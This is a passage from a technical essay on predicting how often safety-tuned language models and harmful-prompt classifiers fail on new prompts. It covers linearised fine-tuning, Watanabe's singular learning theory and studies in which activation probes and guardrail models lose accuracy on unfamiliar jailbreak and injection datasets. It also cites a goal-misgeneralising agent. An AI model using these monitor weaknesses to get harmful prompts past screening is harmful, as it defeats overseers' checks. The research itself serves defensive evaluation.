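That difference is the basis of the best case for carrying the least-squares formula over. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, the model may be nearly linear in the change. Let θ₀ be the pretrained parameters, θ the fine-tuned ones, and f(x; θ) a numerical output for prompt x, such as a score for refusing. For a small change,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

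where g(x) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each parameter. The pretrained model determines g(x) before fine-tuning begins. The gradient therefore plays the part of the covariates, and the parameter changes play the part of the coefficients. If the developer minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared length of θ − θ₀, the result is ridge regression with one covariate per parameter.

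With n training prompts, however, the fit depends on the gradients only through an n × n table. Its entry for prompts i and j is g(xᵢ)·g(xⱼ), which measures how far a parameter change that raises the output on one prompt also raises it on the other. Researchers call this function of two prompts the neural tangent kernel. The table's eigenvalues s₁, …, sₙ give the strength of n separate patterns of change across the training prompts. Ridge regression makes a fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of the change that would fit pattern i exactly, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions:

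effective degrees of freedom = Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)

Take three training prompts with eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0.1, and let λ = 1. Then

9/10 + 1/2 + 0.1/1.1 = 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.09 ≈ 1.49

The model fits almost all of the first pattern, half of the second and hardly any of the third. These fractions sum to 1.49, and the sum would be the same whether the model had a thousand parameters or a trillion. Reducing λ to 0.01 raises the sum to 2.90, and as λ approaches zero it approaches 3, the number of prompts.

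Developers often limit the change by stopping early instead of adding a penalty. In a linear model, t steps of gradient descent with step size η fit a fraction 1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)ᵗ of pattern i. Ten steps of size 0.1 in the same example give 1.00 + 0.65 + 0.10, or about 1.75 degrees of freedom. With either early stopping or a penalty, the calculation assumes that the fine-tuning responses did not influence the pretrained model. If they had already appeared in the pretraining data, the starting outputs would already depend on them, and the formula would leave out that part of the optimism.

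The sum gives the same-input gap. For new prompts, the developer can use the sum in place of d in generalised cross-validation. This works even as the fit becomes exact, when the training error and the formula's divisor both shrink to zero but their ratio approaches a finite value.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested this prediction on image classifiers. They computed the gradients of networks of up to 101 layers, most of them pretrained, and fitted ridge regressions to these gradients on five image datasets, varying the penalty and the number of training images. Using only the training data, they predicted the squared error on new images with a formula devised in the 1970s for smoothing curves. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between predicted and true error was at least 0.979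 on every dataset, and the method remained accurate when the training error was far below the error on new images.

Their comparison of kernels also shows why the degrees of freedom are not enough on their own. The pretrained kernel had a higher effective dimension than the kernel from random initial weights, yet it predicted better. Its strongest patterns were closer to the distinctions the task required. Generalised cross-validation accounts for this through the training error, which is low when the strong patterns match the task.

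This prediction is for the ridge regression, which only approximates the fine-tuned network that developers deploy. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the regression misclassified 19.0% of new images and the fine-tuned network 15.9%. On a set of food photographs, the rates were 21.3% and 15.3%. Even a perfect prediction of the regression's error could therefore be off by several percentage points for the network, which is more than the whole sampling gap in many safety tests.

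### When the approximation holds for language models

Malladi and colleagues tested the linear approximation on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per category, drawing five training sets for each. They checked whether regression on the gradients matched fine-tuning, whether the linear formula reproduced the fine-tuned model's performance, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met their criteria.

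The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the kernel method varied widely by task. With 64 examples per category, ordinary fine-tuning classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.7% accuracy and the kernel method with 89.2%. For sorting questions by type, the figures were 93.2% and 77.8%. The approximation worked best when a prompt turned the task into filling a natural gap in a sentence, but the prompt for sorting questions was only a colon. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem that fine-tuning a very wide network is approximately linear if the pretrained model can already nearly solve the task, because little then needs to change.

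Their criteria were lenient for this purpose. They counted the linear formula as holding if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, a threshold they chose by hand. A formula that misses up to half of the improvement could not give a sampling gap of one or two percentage points. They also measured accuracy on classification tasks, whereas safety training usually shapes whole written answers.

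Two papers from 2026 give firmer conditions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* proves that the kernel stays stable during the fine-tuning of sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders, the usual design for language models. It does not establish whether a particular model is wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, by Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, considers a finite model with the penalty on θ − θ₀ added explicitly, and proves an upper limit on the difference between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation.

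A developer can partly control how tight the limit is. It becomes looser as training continues and when the pretrained model starts with a larger error on the task, and one of its terms grows with the square of that error. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to linear, but Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that too strong a penalty can harm task performance. The theorem also assumes squared error and covers only the training inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the two models agree on new prompts.

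The experiments and the theorem both support the linear approximation best when fine-tuning needs to change the model's outputs only slightly. If a pretrained model complies with most harmful requests, teaching it to refuse changes its outputs a lot, so the approximation is least reliable there. It is more plausible for a light adjustment to a model that already refuses reliably, such as correcting its tone or reducing false refusals. A developer could test the approximation by comparing the linear model's outputs on held-out prompts with the fine-tuned model's. But once those prompts have reference answers, the developer can also use them to estimate the sampling gap without any formula.

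Even an accurate linear approximation would leave a problem of units, because generalised cross-validation predicts squared error, which does not determine the failure rate.

### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

The methods so far estimate the true error, which may turn out higher or lower than the estimate. A generalisation bound instead gives a value that, with a stated probability, the true error will not exceed. This guarantee is valuable for safety, but a bound that permits a failure rate of 100% is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but useless.

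Wei and colleagues found that a common type of bound, based on the size of the fitted coefficients, performed badly even for their linear models. As they added training images, the error on new images fell but the quantity in the bound rose. That quantity correlated negatively with the true error on all five datasets.

Other bounds rely on compression. Suppose that, before seeing the training prompts, a developer fixes a code that assigns every possible fine-tuned model a distinct string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. If the model that training produces has a string of C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training prompts,

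H ≤ T + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where T and H are the failure rates on training prompts and on fresh prompts from the same distribution. The formula allows for the number of models among which training could have chosen. A model with a short code has few competitors, so it is less likely to fit the training prompts by luck.

In the earlier example, a model complied with 1% of 1,000 training prompts and 3% of fresh ones. If 100 bits were enough to describe the model, the 95% confidence bound on its compliance rate for fresh prompts would be 20%. A tighter version of the formula, suited to low failure rates, gives about 10%. At 3,000 bits, less than half a kilobyte, the simple formula exceeds 100%. Fine-tuning that adjusts a million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would need about 550 million training prompts to reduce the added term to ten percentage points. The bound still depends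 on the number of parameters, because more parameters take more bits to describe, and it is only informative if the developer can compress the change drastically.

In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed that such compression is possible when they obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained large language models, including some with nearly a billion parameters. They restricted training to a small number of adjustable quantities and then compressed those. The bounds show that large models can learn regularities that extend beyond their training text, which was in doubt when every available bound was vacuous. But they concern the prediction of text like the pretraining data, so they do not give a failure rate for refusals.

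Testing on fresh prompts gives a much better guarantee than a bound computed from training data. A developer who found 30 failures among 1,000 held-out prompts could put a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate, without knowing anything about the model's parameters. A bound from training data is most useful when examples are too scarce to hold any back. Safety developers rarely have that problem with ordinary prompts, which are easy to write.

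All of these methods assume that new prompts come from the training distribution, so they address only the sampling gap. In the example, they could at best account for the rise from 1% to 3%, not the rise to 12% on role-play and past-tense prompts. The linear approximation suggests one way the larger rise might happen. It implies that fine-tuning changes the output on a new prompt in proportion to that prompt's kernel values with the training prompts. If the gradient for a role-play request is almost perpendicular to the gradients for all the direct questions, the fine-tuned model will respond to it much as the pretrained model did. A developer needs the role-play prompts to calculate this, and must also know how the model should respond to them to turn the result into a failure rate.

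## Models whose parameters cannot be identified: Watanabe's correction

Counting parameters also fails, whatever the size of the training set, because many different parameter settings in a neural network produce exactly the same output, so some changes to the parameters have no effect on the fit. The usual corrections to training error assume that this never happens. The statistician Sumio Watanabe found a correction that does not assume this and uses only the training data.

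### Two parameters that do the work of one

A statistician observes x and y and estimates a and b in the model y = abx + noise, where the noise is normal with variance σ². Predictions depend only on the product ab, so a = 2 and b = 3 give the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6, and no amount of data can distinguish them. A model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of y, so this model is not identifiable. If the true product is zero, every pair (a, b) with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, and these pairs form two lines that cross at the origin.

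The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby parameter values. Its entries are average products of the derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the parameters. For this model, the matrix is E[x²]/σ² times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is proportional to a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so it has no inverse at any parameter values. At a = 2 and b = 0, changing b alters the predictions but changing a does not. At a = b = 0, all four entries are zero.

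AIC's penalty of one unit per parameter assumes that there is a single best parameter value and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from it. Estimates then follow a normal distribution around that value, and each parameter adds the same amount to the gap. Neither condition holds in the example, because all pairs of parameters with the same product fit equally well. AIC would count two parameters, but least squares fits only their product, so the gap is that of a single coefficient.

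Replacing ab with one parameter would fix this example, but many models can't be fixed this way. The parameter count can also be far too low. Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, mentions a model of the form y = a sin(bx) + noise, where the true value of a is 0. If b can be arbitrarily large, the wave can oscillate fast enough to pass arbitrarily close to the responses at almost any set of inputs. Two parameters can then fit the noise almost perfectly, and no best-fitting value exists. Watanabe's theory excludes this case by restricting the parameters to a bounded region.

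The Takeuchi information criterion extends AIC to models that do not contain the true distribution. It replaces d with tr(IJ⁻¹), the sum of the diagonal entries of IJ⁻¹. I is the matrix of average products of the log-probability's first derivatives at the best parameter value, and J is the average curvature of the loss there. If the model is correct, I = J and the trace equals d. But at a = 2 and b = 0, J has a row of zeros, so J⁻¹ does not exist and the correction is undefined.

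### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's theory replaces the number of parameters with a measure of how plentiful good parameter values are. Let K(w) be the expected extra log loss from predicting with parameters w instead of the true distribution. In the example, K is proportional to a²b², and we can scale x so that K = a²b². *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this function to introduce the theory.

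Consider the square in which a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The fraction of it where K is at most ε is √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). For ε = 0.0001, this is 5.6%. In a regular model, which is identifiable and has an invertible Fisher matrix, K might be a² + b². The fraction would then be πε/4, which is 0.008% for the same ε, about 700 times smaller.

The learning coefficient λ is the power of ε at which this fraction shrinks, apart from the logarithm. Watanabe obtains it from the zeta function

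ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

where φ is the prior, the probability density placed on the parameters before seeing data. The integral converges for positive z and has a unique extension to negative values. It becomes infinite at certain points called poles, and λ is the distance from zero to the nearest one. With a uniform prior on the square, φ = 1/4 and the integral splits into two identical factors:

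ζ(z) = ¼ (∫ |a|^(2z) da)² = ¼ (2/(2z + 1))² = 1/(2z + 1)²

The pole is at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2. The squared denominator makes it a double pole, which accounts for the logarithm in the fraction above. For the regular model with a uniform prior on the unit disc, polar coordinates give

ζ(z) = 2 ∫₀¹ r^(2z+1) dr = 1/(z + 1)

so λ = 1. Every regular model has λ = d/2, here 2/2. With ordinary Bayesian prediction, the expected extra loss on new data is approximately λ/n. For 100 observations, that is 0.005 for the product model and 0.01 for the regular one.

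This result alone does not help an analyst with real data, because λ depends on the unknown true distribution as well as on the model and the prior.

### Four errors and the equations that connect them

A Bayesian analyst keeps a distribution over parameter values instead of choosing one. This posterior distribution is proportional to the prior times L^β, where L is the probability of the training data given the parameters and β is called the inverse temperature. Ordinary Bayesian inference uses β = 1, and larger values of β concentrate the posterior on the parameters that fit the training data best.

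There are two ways to predict from the posterior. Bayes prediction averages the predicted probabilities over all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. Gibbs prediction draws one parameter value at random from the posterior and uses it alone. For each method, Watanabe defines one error on new data and one on training data. In the table, q is the true distribution, p_w is the model with parameters w, E_w averages over the posterior, and E_X averages over new data.

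| Prediction | Error on new data | Error on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | B_g = E_X log[q(X)/E_w p_w(X)] | B_t = (1/n) Σ log[q(X_i)/E_w p_w(X_i)] |
| Gibbs | G_g = E_w E_X log[q(X)/p_w(X)] | G_t = E_w (1/n) Σ log[q(X_i)/p_w(X_i)] |

Watanabe proves that, averaged over training sets,

E[B_g] − E[B_t] = 2β(E[G_t] − E[B_t]) + o(1/n)

E[G_g] − E[G_t] = 2β(E[G_t] − E[B_t]) + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with 1/n as n grows. Both gaps therefore equal 2β times a difference between two training errors.

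The Gibbs training error exceeds the Bayes training error when parameter values drawn from the posterior assign different probabilities to the training examples. The functional variance, V, measures this variation by summing the posterior variance of log p_w(X_i) over the training examples. The expected gap between test and training error is approximately βE[V]/n. V resembles the covariance in Efron's identity, since both measure how closely a fit can follow individual responses. For least squares with known noise variance and a nearly flat prior, V is about d at β = 1.

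The errors contain the unknown q, but it cancels from the difference between them. The analyst can therefore use ordinary log losses:

WAIC = Bayes training loss + 2β(Gibbs training loss − Bayes training loss)

Suppose β = 1, the Bayes training loss is 0.110 and the Gibbs training loss is 0.115. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) then predicts a Bayes loss of 0.120 on new data. A second version adds the same correction, 0.010, to the Gibbs training loss and predicts a Gibbs loss of 0.125. Neither calculation requires the analyst to know which parameters are redundant, so non-identifiability alone does not make the gap impossible to estimate.

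### The level of error and the size of the gap

The gap depends on a quantity that Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation, ν. It is the large-sample limit of nβ(E[G_t] − E[B_t]), or half of βE[V]. At β = 1,

E[B_g] ≈ λ/n and E[B_t] ≈ (λ − 2ν)/n

so the learning coefficient sets the level of error on new data, while the singular fluctuation sets the gap, 2ν/n. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν both equal d/2, which is why AIC can manage with one number. They are also equal in the product example, where both are 1/2.

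The quantities λ and ν differ in the model y = a²x + noise when the true coefficient is zero. The zeta function gives λ = 1/4, and numerical integration gives ν ≈ 0.17. The expected Bayes error on new data is then about 0.25/n and the gap about 0.35/n. Someone who assumed the gap was always 2λ/n would predict 0.50/n, about 45% too high. At other temperatures, the expected error on new data depends on both quantities, through (λ − ν)/β + ν. An estimate of a network's learning coefficient is therefore not an estimate of its generalisation gap.

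### Watanabe's simulation

Watanabe tested WAIC on reduced-rank regression, a matrix version of y = abx. The model predicted six outputs from six inputs through H hidden units, using the product of a 6 × H matrix and an H × 6 matrix. The true product had rank 3, so any hidden units beyond three were unnecessary. Each dataset contained 500 observations, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior was almost flat, and β was 1. Watanabe approximated each posterior with a random-walk sampler, discarding the first 5,000 steps and then keeping one parameter value every 200 steps, for a total of 2,000.

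The table gives averages over 25 datasets, with standard deviations in brackets. Errors and WAIC are relative to the true distribution. The d/2n column shows what the error would be if every parameter counted as it does in a regular model.

| Hidden units | Parameters (d) | d/2n | Theory (λ/n) | Bayes error on new data | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | – | – | 6.215 (0.034) | 6.214 (0.230) |
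| 2 | 24 | – | – | 3.013 (0.118) | 2.994 (0.226) |
| 3 | 36 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 (0.0074) | 0.0251 (0.0069) |
| 4 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 (0.0077) | 0.0272 (0.0082) |
| 5 | 60 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 (0.0084) | 0.0302 (0.0087) |
| 6 | 72 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 (0.0088) | 0.0314 (0.0098) |

Models with one or two hidden units cannot represent the truth, so the theory gives no value for them. With six hidden units, the parameter count predicts about twice the actual error. WAIC is much closer to the actual error and is lowest at the true rank. For three or more hidden units, the average WAIC is 9% to 12% too low, though with only 25 datasets this could be partly chance.

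WAIC is less reliable for a single dataset because its standard deviation is about 30% of its average. One estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. Watanabe notes that AIC also varies considerably in regular models.

### The assumptions and a fine-tuned language model

Watanabe's proof assumes independent training examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a severe theoretical weakness" for applications to language, because each word depends on those before it. For pretraining, the paper suggests treating each full-length chunk of text as one observation. In fine-tuning, the natural unit is a prompt with its response. But pairs written from the same template are not independent, so WAIC would probably understate the gap for prompts from new templates.

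The original proof also assumes that some parameter value reproduces the true distribution exactly. In *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2018), Watanabe proves the same equations for a true distribution that no parameter value reproduces, provided that the best parameter value is unique and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. The gap is then tr(IJ⁻¹)/n, as in Takeuchi's criterion. Watanabe concludes that the equations need no condition on the true distribution, but probably neither proof covers a language model, because it has redundant parameters and no setting of them exactly reproduces the annotators who wrote the responses. Urdshals and colleagues cite a later relaxation by Watanabe for this case. It requires the variance of the log-probability ratio between the best parameters and nearby ones to stay within a fixed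 multiple of the ratio's mean, which is hard to check for a large network.

The equations also describe a fixed model as the number of examples, n, grows. One step of Watanabe's proof bounds a discrepancy by a constant divided by log n, a bound that only halves as n rises from 1,000 to a million. Fine-tuning, however, usually involves far more parameters than examples. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, prove that the functional variance still characterises the gap in an overparameterised setting. They approximate it using only the first-order gradients that ordinary training already computes. Their numerical tests used linear regression and neural networks with just over a thousand parameters.

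Watanabe's theory differs most from practice in its use of a posterior over weights. A developer deploys one set of weights found by gradient descent, whereas Bayes prediction averages over all plausible weights. Gibbs prediction is closer to practice because it uses one set at a time, but it draws that set at random from the posterior. Levine points out that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. A developer could sample weights around the fine-tuned ones and compute V from the training prompts. This would estimate the gap in log loss for the sampled weights, but not the failure rate of the deployed model.

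### The local learning coefficient

Most recent work on large networks estimates a local version of λ, which measures how plentiful good parameter values are near the weights that training actually reached. *Patterning* (2026) describes its role in Bayesian learning: among solutions with equal loss, the posterior favours those with a smaller local coefficient. The usual estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(average training loss of sampled nearby weights − training loss of the trained weights)

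with β = 1/log n in theory. The sampler is a form of gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the trained weights.

The theory suits a common fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices. This product has the same structure as ab, and developers usually start with one matrix at zero. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) therefore uses the learning coefficient in place of the parameter count. Exact values remain hard to obtain. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits for small networks. Without known values, researchers struggle to tell whether a sampler has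 run long enough.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, connect the local coefficient λ to more familiar measures of complexity. They prove that at a local minimum of the expected loss on new data, the loss curves in at most 2λ directions. The number of these directions is the rank of the loss's Hessian matrix. In the product example, the loss curves in one direction at a = 2 and b = 0, where 2λ = 1. It curves in no direction at the origin, but 2λ is still 1 there because the coefficient also reflects the slower, fourth-power rise of the loss.

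They then bound the covering number, which is how many loss functions it takes to approximate every function near the best parameters to within a tolerance τ. For τ above a threshold, it is at most a constant-dependent factor raised to the power 2λ, with no explicit dependence on the number of parameters. This leads to a bound on the error on new data:

R(w) ≤ R_S(w) + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here R_S is the training error, B is the largest possible loss, L and C are constants, and δ is the radius of the neighbourhood. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), so a smaller margin η requires more data.

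This is an upper limit on the gap rather than an estimate of it, and it is loose. With L = B = 1 and λ = 1/2, it takes about 920,000 examples for the square-root term alone to fall to 0.1. The proof also requires the trained weights to lie near weights with the lowest possible error on new data, which a developer cannot confirm from the training set. The coefficient also depends on more than the model's predictions. In one of Muta and Imaizumi's examples, three sets of weights give identical predictions but have coefficients of 7, 10.5 and 7, so the bounds differ even though the error on new data is the same. Muta and Imaizumi's experiments with ReLU networks, whose activation function has a kink that violates the smoothness assumption, did not clearly support the result for the rank.

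### Estimates for models with billions of parameters

Urdshals and colleagues estimated local coefficients for the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared these estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Over selected stretches of training, the required number of rounding levels increased almost linearly with the estimate (R² of at least 0.98). This suggests that the estimates contain information about complexity. But both quantities generally rise during training, which would produce some agreement anyway.

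The size of the estimates is harder to defend. Even for models with billions of parameters, they were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues list as unrealistic. The theoretical temperature setting was too unstable to use, and other settings change the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing checkpoints of one model under fixed settings instead of treating a single estimate as the true coefficient.

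Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling around the trained solution. When they pulled the weights back strongly enough to prevent this, the prior determined the estimate. They restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions and measured all 144 components of the model at 154 checkpoints. Their estimate had nearly the same form as half the ridge-regression sum for effective degrees of freedom. The curvatures had no clear break between large and small, so the estimate kept growing as they changed the temperature, with no plateau from which to read off λ.

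Ji and colleagues compared these estimated coefficients with the effect that removing each component had on a bracket-matching task. At the final checkpoint, the rank correlation was 0.64, but it fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Whether the theory has predicted a safety gap

We found no study in which WAIC or a local learning coefficient predicted how often a safety-tuned language model would fail on fresh prompts. The experiments at billion-parameter scale compare the coefficient with compressibility and with the roles of components in pretrained models. Urdshals and colleagues state that their framework does not yet explain the capability gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers have begun to use these methods beyond pretraining, though, as Ji and colleagues mention an application to a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which scores responses during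 training.

A developer could test this directly by computing the functional variance on the training prompts, predicting the log loss on fresh prompts from the same writers, and then measuring that loss. A close match would support an estimate of the sampling gap in log loss.

We still could not estimate the shift gap. Levine lists behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a separate open problem, because solutions with the same training loss can work differently internally and behave differently on other inputs. Levine's example is an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to move right, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. A small learning coefficient would make a solution more likely under the posterior, but the theory does not guarantee that this solution is the one the developer intended.

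## Classifiers of harmful prompts: random splits and unseen datasets

Developers often use a separate classifier to screen prompts before a language model answers them. One common kind is unusually close to the classical setting because it is linear, the language model fixes its covariates in advance, and it can have far fewer coefficients than training examples. If the least-squares analogy failed for language models only because they are non-linear and large, it should work for this classifier.

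### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a prompt is malicious.

To build a linear probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the language model without changing its parameters, and records the activations at one layer and one position in each prompt. The developer then fits a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and an intercept, and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The probe flags a prompt if the probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Probes add little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway.

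Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The main probe used the 4,096 final-layer activations of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B at the last position in the user's message. It had 4,097 coefficients, which each round of cross-validation fitted to about 84,000 prompts. In a least-squares regression of that size with Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error on new inputs would be only 11% higher than the expected training error. The probe is a logistic regression, so this figure doesn't carry over exactly, but its sampling gap should probably be small too.

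### The same probe on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (which use role-play or other framing to get round safety training), attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails or the output of software tools. The benign prompts included ordinary emails and instructions. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, leaving 17, of which six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

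The first test was five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the prompts randomly into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Every test prompt therefore comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts. In the second test, called leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin trained the probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset.

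The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a probe with a high AUC can still make many errors if its threshold is badly chosen.

The probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on official test sets from six of the datasets, but 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. This inflation of 8.4 percentage points means that the probe ranked about 88 in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts wrongly, instead of 4. The sampling gap can explain almost none of this, because AUC cannot exceed 1 and the probe's training score was therefore at most 0.4 points above its cross-validated score. A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, because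 every leave-one-dataset-out probe was trained on at least 90,000 prompts, more than the probes in cross-validation.

The inflation was 8.0 points for probes on Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two small Qwen models from Alibaba. For Llama, Fomin also compared accuracy on the six datasets with official test sets.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
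|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

This comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliarity better than the usual shift gap, which also includes any difference in difficulty. Both accuracies in a row are for prompts from the same source, so difficulty should be similar, although the two samples are not identical. Most of the difference between the two accuracies comes from whether the probe was trained on that source.

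A linear model can therefore have a small, precisely estimated sampling gap and a large shift gap, so non-linearity is not the only reason the least-squares analogy fails. The shift gap also has no single value. It ranges from about 1 to 25 points in the table and depends on which related datasets remain in training. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of the requests in two datasets of direct harmful requests when each dataset was left out separately, but 44.6% when both were left out.

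In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets. The AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to 0.796 on unseen datasets, though the second figure covers only the seven datasets with both malicious and benign prompts. The cross-validated AUC varied little between folds, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, but it poorly predicted the AUC on unseen datasets. Four other probe designs, three of them non-linear, scored between 0.747 and 0.845. All five designs wrongly flagged more than 97% of the prompts in one benign dataset of conversations involving software tools.

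### Do probes learn to recognise datasets?

Fomin suspects that probes partly learn which dataset a prompt came from. If all the prompts in a dataset are malicious, anything that identifies the dataset, such as its formatting, also predicts the label. That cue still helps on the test set of a random split, which contains prompts from the same datasets as the training set, but it doesn't help on a new dataset.

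To check whether the activations contain such cues, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the probe's activations and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The activations clearly contain the cues, but this does not prove that the probe relies on them. Datasets also differ in topic, which may be a legitimate clue to harm.

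The weights on individual features give more direct evidence. Fomin refitted a probe on the autoencoder's features, leaving out one dataset at a time. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign in at least one refit. Yet removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

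Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Removing only irrelevant cues should not have lowered accuracy, so these directions seem to carry information about harm as well. Six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by no more than one point.

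Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found stronger evidence that probes learn superficial patterns. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same pair, but the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar malicious datasets. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data.

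Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammatical structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When they also rephrased the harmless versions, the share fell to between 0% and 17%, so the phrasing had triggered most of the false alarms. These probes may have done worse on unfamiliar data than Fomin's because they were trained on only two datasets instead of 16.

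### Thresholds and known shifts

A new dataset can also raise or lower all the scores together. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four language models on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the safe and the unsafe ones. The AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out types of prompt from this set and 0.67 to 0.84 on prompts from other sources. The drop was larger at a fixed threshold, since one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts from other sources. A developer could choose a better threshold with labelled prompts from the new source, but would have to know about that source first.

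*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Google DeepMind's probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes showed little or no overfitting on validation data, even after 1,000 passes through the training set, but those trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The researchers improved the results by changing how the probe combines scores from different positions in the prompt and by training on more varied data. They could do this because they knew in advance that the probes would face long prompts. Jailbreaks and long conversations remained a problem.

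### Guardrail models on public and new prompts

Guardrail models do the same job as probes but are complete language models fine-tuned to classify text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Richard Young tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suspects that public prompts had contaminated the training data but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it.

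The two sets also differ in class balance, which can produce a gap by itself. The public set had 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts, while the new set had 135 harmful and only 10 benign. A guardrail that catches 22% of harmful prompts and correctly passes 97% of benign ones in both sets would score 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one, a gap of 24 points. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B has almost exactly these rates overall, and its reported gap is 26.2 points.

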